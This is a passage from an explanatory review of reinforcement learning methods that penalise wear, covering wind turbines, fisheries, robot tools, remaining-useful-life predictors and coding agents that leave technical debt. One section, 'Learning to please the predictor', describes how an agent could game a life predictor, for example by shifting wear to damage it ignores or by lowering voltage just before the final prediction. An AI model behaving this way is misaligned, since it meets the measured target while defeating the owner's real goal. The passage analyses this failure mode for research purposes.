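The gain also depends on which part wears out first. When the only limit was blade bending under wind pressure, the best plan more than tripled lifetime energy by cutting damage to a quarter. But the turbine would have to run for about 100 years to produce that much energy, and its tower would be unlikely to last that long. *Wind turbine operational optimization considering revenue and fatigue objectives* instead minimizes fatigue subject to a constraint on cumulative revenue. This method reduced fatigue in all the turbine's components.

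### Load limits in reinforcement learning for wind farms

Reinforcement learning studies of wind farms cover much shorter timescales. Their agents usually learn wake steering, in which an upstream turbine turns slightly away from the wind. The turbine loses some power but pushes its wake away from the turbines behind it.

*WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of simulated wind farms for training such agents, including five with the layouts of real farms. The reward is the farm's power minus a weight α times a load penalty. The weight is fixed, with a default of 1 after scaling, so the reward sets no upper limit on damage. In the more detailed of the two simulators, the penalty adds up the sizes of the bending forces on the blades. A steady force therefore counts as much as a fluctuating one of the same average size, although fatigue comes mainly from the fluctuations.

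The benchmark contains one strict budget. A turbine may spend at most 10% of its time turning, and the environment blocks any action that would exceed the limit. This protects the turning mechanism whatever the agent has learned, but it doesn't limit the load on the blades.

Policies trained in the simpler simulator and tested on three turbines in the detailed one produced 15% more power than turbines that just faced the wind. After a simulated day of further training in the detailed simulator, the average gain had fallen to zero. An agent that keeps learning on a real farm could lose its advantage in the same way while adding to the turbines' wear.

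Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a damage cap in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained three agents, one for each turbine in a row, with a shared reward for producing more power than turbines that faced the wind. A neural network estimated the damage-equivalent load on each turbine's blades over the previous ten minutes. If the highest load exceeded the highest load in ordinary operation by more than 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the version, the agents received a penalty equal to the excess.

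The researchers tested the agents for 3,000 seconds in turbulence that was not used in training. Every version produced more power than ordinary operation. Agents without a cap increased the blade load on the second turbine but reduced it on the front one. The versions with 20% and 30% caps limited the increase and mostly stayed below their caps. The 10% version stayed near its cap and sometimes exceeded it. Both the 10% and 30% versions produced more power than the 20% version.

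Åstrand and colleagues attribute the violations to the unfamiliar turbulence. But the 10% version was also still incurring penalties late in training, when the other two had stopped. The cap can be met, since turbines that face the wind don't exceed the ordinary load. The fixed penalty may have been too weak to outweigh the extra power. A multiplier would have kept rising as long as the violations continued.

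Even a cap that always held would say little about the turbine's life. Using Requate and colleagues' exponents, a load that stayed at the cap would multiply the rate of damage as follows:

| Increase in equivalent load | Damage rate, blades | Damage rate, tower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 2.2 times |

Wind blows straight along a row of turbines only part of the time. If it did so for 5% of the year, and those hours normally caused 5% of the year's blade damage, running at the 10% cap during them would add 8% to annual damage. Running at the 30% cap would add 64%. The effect on the turbine's life therefore depends on how often the agents use the allowance, which a 50-minute test can't show.

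Capping the damage in each episode enforces a lifetime limit if each cap is an absolute amount and the caps add up to no more than the lifetime budget. But this can be wasteful, because the agent can't save unused allowance for later episodes. A cap of 1/600 of a life per episode would forbid hard use of the factory machine, and the owner would earn 60,000 instead of 64,660.

Requate and colleagues describe an arrangement that would connect the two timescales. A fast controller runs the turbine from second to second. At intervals from ten minutes to several days, a slower program compares the damage so far with the lifetime plan and adjusts the fast controller's settings. Engineers revise the plan only after months or years. A trained agent could serve as the fast controller if its policy took the current price or remaining budget as an input. Requate and colleagues also note that three earlier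 controllers with fatigue tracking were tested for at most 600 seconds, which is too short to judge any long-term benefit.

### A stock that grows back

A machine's budget only shrinks, but a fish stock replaces some of what a fleet takes. In the standard logistic model, a stock of s fish with growth rate 0.3 and capacity 1,000 grows in one season by

0.3 · s · (1 − s/1,000).

The stock grows fastest at 500 fish, when it adds 75 each season. A fleet can catch the maximum sustainable yield of 75 fish every season and leave 500 each time.

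Suppose an agent starts with 500 fish and its return is the total catch over ten seasons. If it fishes sustainably, it catches 75 fish a season, for a total of 750. If it instead catches 75 in each of the first nine seasons and all 575 in the tenth, its total is 1,250. If the next episode starts with another 500 fish, the agent never experiences an empty sea. In reality, a fleet that takes the extra 500 fish loses the 75 it could have caught every season from then on.

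Slower overfishing is harder to notice. If the fleet catches 80 fish a season, the stock falls only from 500 to 448 in ten seasons, and the total catch is 50 higher than under sustainable fishing. But growth slows as the stock shrinks, and in the 36th season fewer than 80 fish are left to catch. Two seasons later, the total catch is higher under sustainable fishing.

Discounting can have the same effect even without a final season. If fishing costs nothing and the price of fish is constant, a discount factor of 0.95 per season lowers the best stock to leave in the sea from 500 to about 412. If the discount factor is below about 0.77, the best policy is to catch all the fish at once, because the stock grows by at most 30% a season, too slowly to make up for the discounting.

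The agent in the ten-season example stops emptying the stock if each fish left at the end of the episode is given a higher value than a fish caught. *Mathematical model for sustainable fisheries resource management accounting for size spectrum* (2026) includes such an end value for anglers catching ayu, a Japanese river fish. The modeled angler wants a large catch over the season but may also value the fish that remain when it ends.

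A limit on the catch works better if it depends on the stock. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses a harvesting model in which, under certain conditions, the best rule is to catch only the fish in excess of a fixed target stock. With a target of 500, the fleet would catch 75 in a normal season, more after a good one, and nothing if the stock fell to 480. With a fixed quota of 75, the fleet would keep taking fish after a bad season and could push the stock into decline.

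### What learning agents do with a fishery

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulated fishery with logistic growth and random variation. An agent that maximized each period's profit caught the most the simulation allowed, 50% above the maximum sustainable yield. It earned more than the optimal policy until the stock collapsed after about 15 periods. After that, it caught only the little that grew back and earned about a sixth of the optimal profit.

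The survey scored each method by the profit it lost over 500 periods compared with the optimal policy, averaged over 20 runs:

| Method | Profit lost |
|---|---|
| Estimates the growth model, then plans | 14 to 15 |
| Q-learning, with no growth model | 275 |
| Always catches half the sustainable maximum | 447 |
| Maximizes each period's profit | 753 |

The planning methods did so well partly because their designers gave them the correct form of the growth equation. They only had to estimate its numbers, and their estimates of the growth rate and capacity were within 3% of the true values on average. Q-learning, a basic method that estimates the return from each action by trial and error, still beat the cautious fixed catch. But the collapse was fairly quick, and it fell within the effective horizon of 20 periods set by the survey's discount factor of 0.95. The test therefore doesn't show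 that Q-learning could detect a decline lasting hundreds of periods.

In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) trained agents in simulated 1,000-year episodes to manage walleye, a freshwater fish, in lakes in Alberta, Canada. An exceptionally large generation of young fish appears about once every 40 years in the simulation, so a typical episode includes about 25 of them. Long episodes also weaken the incentive to empty the lake at the end, because one final catch adds little to the total from 1,000 years of fishing.

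Reinforcement learning offered no advantage in total catch over a well-tuned simple rule. The agent that observed only the stock's total weight scored 250, compared with 253 for a tuned rule that reduces fishing when the stock is low and 237 for a constant fishing rate. These differences are small, since scores varied by about 25 between episodes. A standard, untuned version of the low-stock rule scored 229.

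When only large fish counted, an agent that also observed the average weight of the fish scored about 30% higher than any other policy. It stopped fishing after a large generation appeared, waited roughly 8 to 15 years for the fish to grow, and then caught many of them in a short burst. An agent that observed only total weight couldn't distinguish many small fish from a few large ones, and it did no better than a constant fishing rate.

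In the earlier *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), an agent with no model of the fish population learned a nearly optimal policy. It stopped all fishing when the stock was low and left somewhat more fish than the best policy would. Leaving somewhat too many fish reduces the catch only slightly. In the logistic example, leaving 550 fish each season instead of 500 still allows a catch of 74.

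## Rewards built on predicted remaining life

A damage budget records how much of a machine's life is gone. Maintenance engineers usually want to know how much is left, which they call the remaining useful life (RUL). Predicting it is the work of a branch of engineering called prognostics. An agent's reward can include a penalty for missing a chosen lifetime, or add a bonus at the end of an episode for a long predicted life. The agent can also observe the prediction while its reward depends only on money.

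### From readings to a lifetime

A prognostic model needs an estimate of the current damage, a rule for how damage grows under load, and an assumption about future use. Bellani, Compare and colleagues, in *Towards Developing a Novel Framework for Practical PHM*, simulated a pump with a fatigue crack that starts at 1 mm and causes failure at 100 mm. The crack grows faster as it gets longer, and it grows 16 times as fast at the highest of the pump's eight output levels as at the lowest. To predict the remaining useful life (RUL), a program starts from the crack length measured by a noisy sensor and applies the growth rule until the crack reaches 100 mm. At the lowest output level, a new pump lasts about 6,000 hours.

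A prediction of remaining life depends as much on the assumed future use as on the measured damage. If the factory machine from the earlier examples has used 0.4 of its life, it has 300 hard episodes left, or 1,200 gentle ones. According to Bellani and colleagues, prognostic models generally assume that use will stay constant or follow some pattern that the operator doesn't control. That is reasonable for a machine with a fixed workload, but a learning agent changes how the machine runs, so its choices can make the prediction wrong.

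### A lifetime to aim for

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (2019), by Mayank Jha and colleagues, is an early example of using remaining useful life (RUL) as a target. At full voltage, the shaft of its simulated electric motor wore out in 3.4 seconds. The researchers wanted it to last 9 seconds, so the desired RUL started at 9 seconds and fell by one second every second. At each step, a program predicted the actual RUL on the assumption that the voltage would stay the same, and the agent received a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between the predicted and desired RUL. After about 1,500 training episodes, the agent had learned to make the shaft last roughly 9 seconds.

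The shaft lasted longer only because the trained controller ran it more slowly. In this model, wear is proportional to the angle the shaft turns through, so the shaft always fails after turning 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The controller spread that rotation over 9 seconds.

The reward also has no term for useful work. It penalizes current, speed and voltage, which are all lowest when the motor is off. The agent runs the motor only because a stopped motor would last far longer than the target, and the squared gap penalizes a life that is too long as much as one that is too short.

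A target suits an owner who has already scheduled the replacement and has no use for extra life. But because the prediction assumes constant use, matching the target at every step means spreading the wear evenly over time, which a damage budget doesn't require.

Engineers have since tried to extend component life in more realistic machines. *Prognostics Aware Control Design for Extended Remaining Useful Life*, by Thuillier, Jha and colleagues, covers a reusable rocket engine. *A Health Aware Control Design for Extending the Remaining Useful Life* (2026), by Käki, Singh and colleagues, covers a hydraulic actuator whose pump leaks more as it wears.

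### A bonus for a tool that lasts

A robot on the Moon or in a collapsed building may have to do many jobs with one general-purpose tool and no spare. In *Prolonging Tool Life*, Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to use such tools without breaking them early. Its two tasks were to push a 2-kilogram cylinder across a carpet to a goal, and to press down a door handle and pull the door open. The tools were flat plastic shapes, thick in some places and narrow in others.

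After each training episode, a program works out the tool's RUL:

1. Finite element analysis, a simulation that divides the tool into many small elements, calculates the stress in each element throughout the episode.
2. Rainflow counting turns each element's stress history into cycles.
3. Basquin's law and Miner's rule turn the cycles into damage, Dᵢ for element i.
4. The program converts the damage into a predicted life, ηᵢ = 1/Dᵢ − 1, and takes the lowest value of any element as the RUL of the tool.

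If the worst-loaded element uses up 0.002 of its life in an episode, the remaining useful life (RUL) is 1/0.002 − 1, or 499. A new tool could repeat the episode 499 more times before that element failed. Another element with damage of 0.0004 per episode could last 2,499 more episodes, but the tool would already have broken.

The agent receives an ordinary task reward at each step, such as a penalty for the cylinder's distance from the goal. A bonus for tool life arrives at the end:

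R_life = (η − η_low)/(η_high − η_low) if the task succeeded, and 0 otherwise.

Without the success condition, the agent could earn an enormous bonus by never touching anything, because an unused tool suffers no damage.

A bonus that arrives only at the end gives the agent little information about which push did the damage. Wu and colleagues therefore add a share of it to every step of the episode:

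r_t + γ_b^(T−t) · R_life

where r_t is the task reward, T is the last step, and γ_b is 0.95 for episodes of 20 steps. The last step receives the whole bonus and the first a little over a third of it.

This matters because the learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, estimates an action's value partly from the state that follows. The agent observes positions but not the strain on the tool. Two pushes that move the cylinder to the same place therefore lead to states with the same estimated value, even if one strained the tool badly. Adding a share of the bonus to each step links every push directly to the outcome of its own episode. But an early push receives a smaller share than a late one, even though the same stress does the same damage at either time.

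### A scale that moves with the agent

The bonus needs values for the limits η_low and η_high, but nobody knows in advance how long a tool can last. Wu and colleagues therefore set the limits from the agent's past results, a method they call adaptive reward normalization. The program stores the RULs from up to 500 recent successful episodes and finds their 5th and 95th percentiles. After every episode, it moves each limit a fifth of the way toward the new percentile, so that one unusual result can't disrupt training. It also recalculates the bonuses of old episodes before learning from them again.

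Suppose the limits are 500 and 2,500. An episode with a remaining useful life (RUL) of 1,500 then earns a bonus of 0.5. If the agent improves until the limits are 1,500 and 5,500, the same episode earns no bonus. The bonus therefore keeps rewarding improvement over the agent's recent results.

The weight of tool life relative to the task in the reward also changes during training, for reasons unrelated to what a tool is worth. With limits of 500 and 2,500, another 100 runs of life add 0.05 to the bonus. If the limits later narrow to 2,500 and 2,600 because nearly all the agent's results fall in that range, another 100 runs add a full point. The formula gives a negative bonus below the lower limit, so a successful episode can get a smaller bonus than a failed one.

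To test the method, the researchers also trained agents with a fixed bonus of 1 − 1/η. These agents improved only to a limited extent during training, and for all four shapes their tools had shorter predicted lives than with adaptive scaling. But the fixed bonus was very weak, since raising the RUL from 100 to 1,000 increases it by only 0.009. For small amounts of damage, 1/η is almost equal to D, so this bonus is practically a damage penalty of 1 for using up a whole tool. The comparison shows that such a small penalty has little effect, but it doesn't test adaptive scaling against a fixed penalty of a sensible size.

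### Results in simulation and on a real robot

In the simulated pushing task, the tool's average remaining useful life (RUL) over 100 trials was 1.33 to 8.01 times that achieved by an agent trained on the task reward alone, depending on the tool. Both agents left the cylinder about equally close to the goal. In the door task, the average RUL was 4.61 times as high for one tool and 6.49 times as high for another, and both agents always opened the door.

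The paper gives the largest gain in simulation as 8.01 in the abstract but 12.54 in the introduction. The results support 8.01, which is the largest gain they include for either task.

Wu and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm until the tools broke. They printed two of the shapes in plastic and cut small notches along them to speed up failure. The table shows the average number of successful runs over three trials.

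| Task and tool | Task reward only | With life bonus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 | 2.0 times |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | more than 900 | more than 3.2 times |
| Door, tool 1 | 611 | more than 1,900 | more than 3.1 times |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 | 1.6 times |

In two cases the researchers stopped the test before the tool failed, so the true gains are larger than the table shows. The differences are far greater than the variation between trials, and the tools tended to break where the simulation had predicted the shortest life. This is good evidence that the method makes real tools last longer, but weaker evidence for the size of the simulated gains, since the second tool's advantage in the door task fell from 6.49 times in simulation to 1.6 times in the real tests. The notches change the stresses, and predicted life is very sensitive to stress. With an exponent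 of 5 in Basquin's law, an error of about a third in the relative stress would explain the whole drop.

### Why low torque did not protect every tool

The torque at the end of the robot's arm is much easier to measure than the stress inside a tool. It is also a plausible proxy for wear, since a robot that pushes gently should strain its tool less. Wu and colleagues trained another set of agents to keep torque low, using the same adaptive scaling. Predicted life improved somewhat for three of the four tools, but the second tool did badly, and the fourth did not last nearly as long as it did with the RUL bonus.

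The torque measurement leaves out the shape of the tool. For a flat bar of fixed width, bending stress is proportional to the bending load divided by the square of the thickness. If the agent finds a contact point that reduces the load by 20% but bends a section half as thick, the stress there is 0.8 × 4, or 3.2 times as high. If life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of stress, this shortens the section's life by a factor of more than 300. In the experiment, the low-torque agents pushed with the parts of the second and fourth tools where internal stress was highest. The agents with the RUL bonus moved the contact to thicker parts, even where those were less convenient for the task.

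### One episode as a forecast of a lifetime

The formula 1/D − 1 assumes that every later episode will load the tool the same way as this one. In the pushing task, the cylinder starts in a different place each episode, so the loads vary and averaging the predictions can be badly misleading.

Suppose one policy always uses 1/1,000 of the tool's life. Another uses 1/100 in half of its episodes and 1/3,000 in the other half.

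| | Steady policy | Uneven policy |
|---|---|---|
| RUL after each episode | 999 | 99 or 2,999 |
| Average RUL | 999 | 1,549 |
| Average damage per episode | 0.0010 | 0.0052 |
| Episodes the tool actually lasts | 1,000 | about 194 |

A bonus proportional to remaining useful life (RUL) favors the uneven policy, although its tools last about a fifth as long. The simulated gains are also ratios of average RULs, so a few very gentle trials can raise them. The researchers avoided this problem on the real robot by counting runs until the tool broke.

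The prediction can also be too low. Suppose the robot can push with either the left or the right edge of a tool, and each push uses 1/500 of that edge's life. The RUL is 499 after every episode, whichever edge the robot used. A robot that alternated would get 1,000 runs from the tool, but it would earn no extra bonus for alternating. The agent also can't learn to spare a worn edge, because every training episode starts with a new tool and the agent doesn't observe the tool's condition. Wu and colleagues suggest adding a higher-level controller to switch between trained policies as the tool wears. On a real robot, this controller would need another source of information about wear, because their stress calculation runs only in simulation.

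RUL is also a number of runs, so it doesn't measure what each run is worth. A new factory machine has an RUL of 1,999 with gentle use and 499 with hard use, regardless of the price of a replacement. But hard use is the right choice if a replacement costs 2,000, and gentle use is right if it costs 200,000.

An engineer who knows the price of damage can solve both the averaging problem and the missing price. Since D = 1/(η + 1), the charge for an episode is

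λD = λ/(η + 1),

where λ is the price of a whole life. At a price of 20,000, the formula gives the familiar charges of 10 for a gentle episode and 40 for a hard one. In the table above, the uneven policy would pay about five times as much as the steady one. The stress simulation is still useful, because it supplies D. But once D is known, converting it to a lifetime adds no information and makes the reward harder to average correctly.

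### Learning to please the predictor

An agent that searches for a long predicted life will also find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose a tool would last 1,000 runs with any of ten grips, but each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 20%. The highest of the ten predictions will be about 1,300 runs on average. A learning agent compares far more than ten options, and it can keep returning to any whose predicted life is too long.

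As with a damage charge, an agent can shift wear to where the model doesn't count it. Wu and colleagues' calculation covers fatigue but not abrasion, so an agent could reduce the predicted damage by sliding the tool along an object, even if this scraped away the tool's surface. An agent could also exploit the assumption about future use. In the motor example, the predicted RUL changes as soon as the voltage does. If the reward depended only on the prediction at the end of an episode, the agent could run the motor hard and reduce the voltage just before that prediction.

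Running real parts to failure, as the tool researchers did, is the most direct protection, but it is expensive. Bellani and colleagues point out that operators of critical machines avoid failures, so few complete lifetimes are available to compare with the predictions.

### Predictions as observations

The pump study gives the agent RUL predictions but leaves them out of the reward. Every 12 hours, the agent chooses one of the eight output levels or stops the pump for maintenance. It observes the time of day, the demand and eight predicted lifetimes, one for each level. These predictions describe the pump's condition, but none is its actual remaining life, because the agent will keep changing the level. The reward is revenue minus penalties for missing the demand and the costs of maintenance and breakdowns, so the agent has to learn what longer life is worth.

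The resulting policy was sensible in most respects. When demand was low, usually at night, the agent scheduled maintenance once the crack reached about 77 mm. If the crack was approaching that length and demand was very low, the agent ran the pump at the lowest level, which made the pump more likely to survive until the busier daytime. When demand was high, the agent rarely stopped the pump for maintenance. Some choices were harder to explain, such as running a pump with a small crack more gently than one with a medium crack. Bellani and colleagues acknowledge that managers would have to follow such advice without fully understanding it.

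The agent's average reward was 41.93, about 2% higher than the better of two simple rules with well-chosen maintenance thresholds, which averaged 41.13 and 40.93. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 12 hours, the effective horizon is 50 days, while a new pump at the lowest level lasts about 250 days. The discount may therefore have hidden some of the benefit of sparing a new pump.

Bellani and colleagues start each training episode from a randomly chosen condition, so the agent also trains on long cracks. But the method needs a simulator that can show how each action changes later predictions. A predictor trained only on past sensor data can't do this directly. In their case study, all eight predictions come from the same crack measurement, so the crack length alone would have given the agent about as much information.

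Giving an agent information about wear doesn't help much if the reward handles wear poorly. In *Integration of Condition Information in UAV Swarm Management to increase System Availability*, Dingeldein trained a swarm of simulated drones to search an area together. Each drone observed the wind and the condition of every drone. Flying into the wind causes the most wear, so the reward gave a worn drone 5 points for each move across the wind and took away 1 point for any other move. Drones in good condition lost 5 points for flying across the wind and gained 1 for flying with or against it.

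The training had little effect on the drones' routes. Worn drones made 23% of their moves into the wind and 52% across it, compared with 27% and 50% for drones in better condition. A drone that ignored the wind and moved equally often in all four directions would make 25% and 50%. The points for wear competed with points for covering new ground and staying in the air. Dingeldein set them by trial and error and found that small changes in the reward could alter the drones' behavior considerably. The points were not based on a damage model or repair costs, so Dingeldein had no independent way to tell which values were right.

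### When nobody knows how fast a machine wears

All these predictions need a wear rate, and Maass proves that an agent with only one machine can't learn this rate without wearing the machine. Learning it can use up a large share of the machine's life. Suppose one factory machine lasts 500 hard episodes and another, which looks identical, lasts 1,000. After n hard episodes, their damage differs by n/500 − n/1,000, or n/1,000. If a single wear reading has a typical error of 0.05, the difference reaches twice that error after 100 episodes. By then the faster-wearing machine has lost 20% of its life. With gentle use, the same difference takes 400 episodes to appear and uses up the same 20%.

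How much a machine must wear before its wear rate can be estimated depends on the sensor. In Maass's simulated knees, the agent's observations contained almost no information about an individual's wear rate. Without the noise and the differences in sensitivity between people, the same signal would have explained 63% to 75% of the variation in wear rates. Half the assumed noise was enough to hide it. An engineer who can fit a better sensor may therefore be able to estimate the rate early and use an ordinary remaining-useful-life (RUL) model. Data from other machines of the same type would also help.

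Maass instead uses a pain-like signal that doesn't require an estimate of the wear rate. The signal for each kind of work rises with the load on the joint and the damage already done, and is present only while the agent does that work. The agent is a simulated floor layer that once a year chooses the best-paid mix of eight kinds of working day, subject to a limit on total remembered pain. It assumes that work it hasn't yet tried is painless.

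Memory matters because of this last assumption. When one job hurts, the agent moves to the best-paid job it hasn't tried, which may be just as harmful. An agent that remembers the pain of each job eventually runs out of harmful jobs to try, but if it remembers only the latest year, the old job soon looks painless again. Agents with this short memory went back to heavy work an average of 6.6 times in a working life, while agents with a lasting memory never did.

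The table compares working lives in four simulated worlds. The cautious agents did gentle work from the start without any signal.

| World | Full effort, no signal | Cautious from the start | Signal, short memory | Signal, lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor layer's knee (age) | 55.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Care robot (months) | 51 | 168 | 323 | 289 |
| Rover (months) | 120 | 301 | 316 | 318 |
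| Fleet of machines (months) | 75 | 86 | 76 | 100 |

For the knees, the signal with lasting memory extended working life in 69% of cases and never shortened it. It raised average career output from 33.7 to 36.1, although 23% of the individuals produced less. Working cautiously from the start led to an even longer working life but an output of only 34.4. Maass doesn't consider this a fair comparison because a new floor layer doesn't know which work is gentlest. But an employer often does know and could tell the worker.

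Memory was most useful in the fleet. Each machine had one kind of work it couldn't tolerate, and there was no way to tell which until the first incident. A third incident destroyed the machine. Trained agents with both the signal and memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without memory. The 100 months in the table is the full length of the test, so the actual gain in life may be larger.

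The care robot did better without the lasting memory. It could calculate the strain of every job from its motor signals and a known table of loads, so it didn't need to try a job to learn whether it was harmful. In the rover's world, wear was fully predictable from load. Simple caution gave most of the benefit, and memory added almost nothing. Maass concludes that a damage signal is worthwhile only when a machine's particular weakness is unpredictable, is easy to avoid, and has serious consequences if ignored.

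The result for the knees also depends on what other protection exists. When a work rule limited kneeling for everyone, including workers without a signal, the signal and memory shortened the average working life by about a year, and 44% of individuals were worse off. A company with well-chosen exposure limits for its machines may likewise gain little from a more complex controller.

### Robots whose joints are already weak

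Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, study how a robot should move after damage has happened. They multiply the agent's command to each joint by that joint's health, a value between 0 and 1, so a joint with a health of 0.5 carries out half of each command. A neural network estimates the health of every joint by comparing the last ten commands with the robot's movements. The policy receives these estimates and can rely more on the healthier joints.

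In simulation, this worked much better than training the robot with randomly weakened joints. The table shows average results with weakened joints for a two-legged robot called Cassie, a simpler walking figure and a robot arm.

| Task | Trained with healthy joints | Trained with weak joints, no estimate | Trained with health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie on flat ground (return) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
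| Simple walker (return) | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Arm stacking cubes (success rate) | 12% | 11% | 27% |

Replacing the separate estimates with a single health value for the whole robot reduced performance to 82% of the full method's, so knowing which joints are weak helps. The largest gain, 928% for Cassie with six to eight weak joints, is partly due to how badly the ordinary controller did, with a return of 3.9 compared with 40.5 for the new one.

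A weak joint is easier to detect than early fatigue because the robot immediately moves less than commanded. A metal part can lose much of its fatigue life while still responding normally, so ten steps of movement would not reveal the damage.

The method also gives the agent no reason to prevent wear. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent's actions don't affect the joints' health, just as they didn't affect the friction in the Rusting Pendulum. On a real robot, shifting effort to the healthy joints would increase their load and could wear them out sooner.

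## Coding agents and the later cost of the code they leave

A coding agent is a language model that can read a software project's files, run commands and edit the code. Its changes stay in the repository (the store of the project's files and their history), and the next person or agent has to build on those changes. A change that meets an immediate need can make later work harder, and programmers have called the extra work technical debt since the early 1990s.

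### A fresh repository for every task

*SPROUT* (2026), a paper on training agents for long coding tasks, describes the standard training method. The agent attempts a task, an automatic check such as a set of tests examines the final result, and training updates the policy based on the outcome. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) at Alibaba explains where such tasks come from. A program takes a past change to a public project, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the repository to its state just before the fix. The program then gives the agent a description of the problem, and the agent earns the reward only if the tests pass.

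For a coding agent, an episode is one task, and the health state is the condition of the codebase. The next episode usually starts from code that human developers wrote, so the reset erases any damage the agent did. Two fixes that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one will take a developer a week to clean up next year.

### Debt has no agreed unit

Technical debt is only partly like mechanical wear. A programmer can rewrite a bad function in an afternoon, whereas metal can't regain its fatigue life. A change can also make later work easier, for example by reorganizing code that the next task will need. And codebases have no known limit on hasty fixes equivalent to the damage total of 1 at which a part fails. Debt does no harm in code that nobody will touch again, though, just as wear doesn't matter on a machine that the owner is about to scrap.

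Technical debt has a principal, the work of fixing the problem, and interest, the extra work every task takes until someone fixes it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) measured the interest on one small debt. Many projects keep a file of instructions that agents read at the start of each session. In one project, the file gave a command for running certain tests, but developers had moved those tests to another folder. The researchers planted bugs and had two models fix them with the command left outdated, corrected or removed from the file.

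Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run, or a third more, with the outdated line than with the corrected one. It fixed the bug in nearly every run either way, so its success rate did not reflect the extra work. In 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated line, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The researchers detected no extra effort for the other model, or for either model with two other outdated instructions. No agent corrected any of the files.

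If a flaw wastes two tool calls in each of 500 later sessions, it wastes 1,000 calls in total, even if a one-line edit would fix it. An agent whose reward covers only its own session gains nothing by making that edit. This technical debt is unusually easy to measure because it can be counted in tool calls alone. There is no accepted way to put wasted tool calls, failed tests and tangled functions on a common scale.

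### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. The agent writes a program for a problem's first checkpoint, then keeps extending its own code, which is never reset, as the requirements grow. In one problem, a tool for searching Python files later has to handle JavaScript and C++, then match patterns in the structure of code, and finally support three more languages. The agent sees neither the tests nor its earlier conversations, and it decides how to organize the program.

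The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few large functions. They give each function f a mass of

mass(f) = CC(f) · √SLOC(f),

where SLOC is the number of lines of source code and CC is the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the function. Each extra branch adds one. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

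Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions that each have 25 lines and a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 200, and the ten small ones have a combined mass of 200, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent implements the next feature by adding 44 lines and five branches to the large function, erosion rises to 0.6. If it puts the same code in a new function, erosion falls to about 0.45.

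Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the latest versions of the human repositories. In an extreme case, one model's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the model kept adding nearly identical branches for each new option.

Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but that comparison is less reliable because the steps aren't equivalent. A checkpoint adds substantial features to a small new program, while a sampled human commit (a recorded change) may alter a few lines of a mature one.

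The agents also became less successful as they progressed, on average passing the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints but 35.5% of last ones, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The best agent passed all the tests at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and none completed a whole problem. These results don't prove that bad code caused the later failures, since the later requirements may have been harder.

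*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' scores in real repositories fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when the agents worked through a series of dependent tasks on their own code. The agents kept adding features but also broke old ones, and errors accumulated faster than they could fix them. Here too, a failure could come from the task itself or from the code the agent inherited.

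### The same task on human and agent code

To separate these causes, a researcher can give an agent the same later task twice, once on human code and once on agent code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with a method they call CodeThread:

1. Start with a repository and a real problem that its developers later fixed.
2. Delete the bodies of selected functions and have an agent write them again.
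3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes all the existing tests but doesn't already solve the later problem.
4. Have the same agent model solve the later problem on the human version and on the agent version.

The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent worked on agent code. The second column gives the number of shared tasks for each rate.

| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
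|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but some of the differences are tiny. Each difference in the Multilingual row is one task, and none in the FeatBench row is more than two. Across all 406 shared tasks, the success rate was 51.2% on human code and 45.8% on agent code. GPT-5 solved the same number of tasks on both, while GLM 4.7's success rate was nearly 10 points lower on agent code.

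Each model attempted each task only once per version, so some of the mismatches are due to chance. In the full data, exactly one of the two attempts succeeded in 454 cases, and in 64% of those, it was the attempt on human code. Chance alone would give a nearly even split, so the effect is very likely real.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies damage that arises in ordinary work, instead of having agents rewrite deleted functions. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks each, drawn from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with its own. The researchers tested five coding systems with two language models, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

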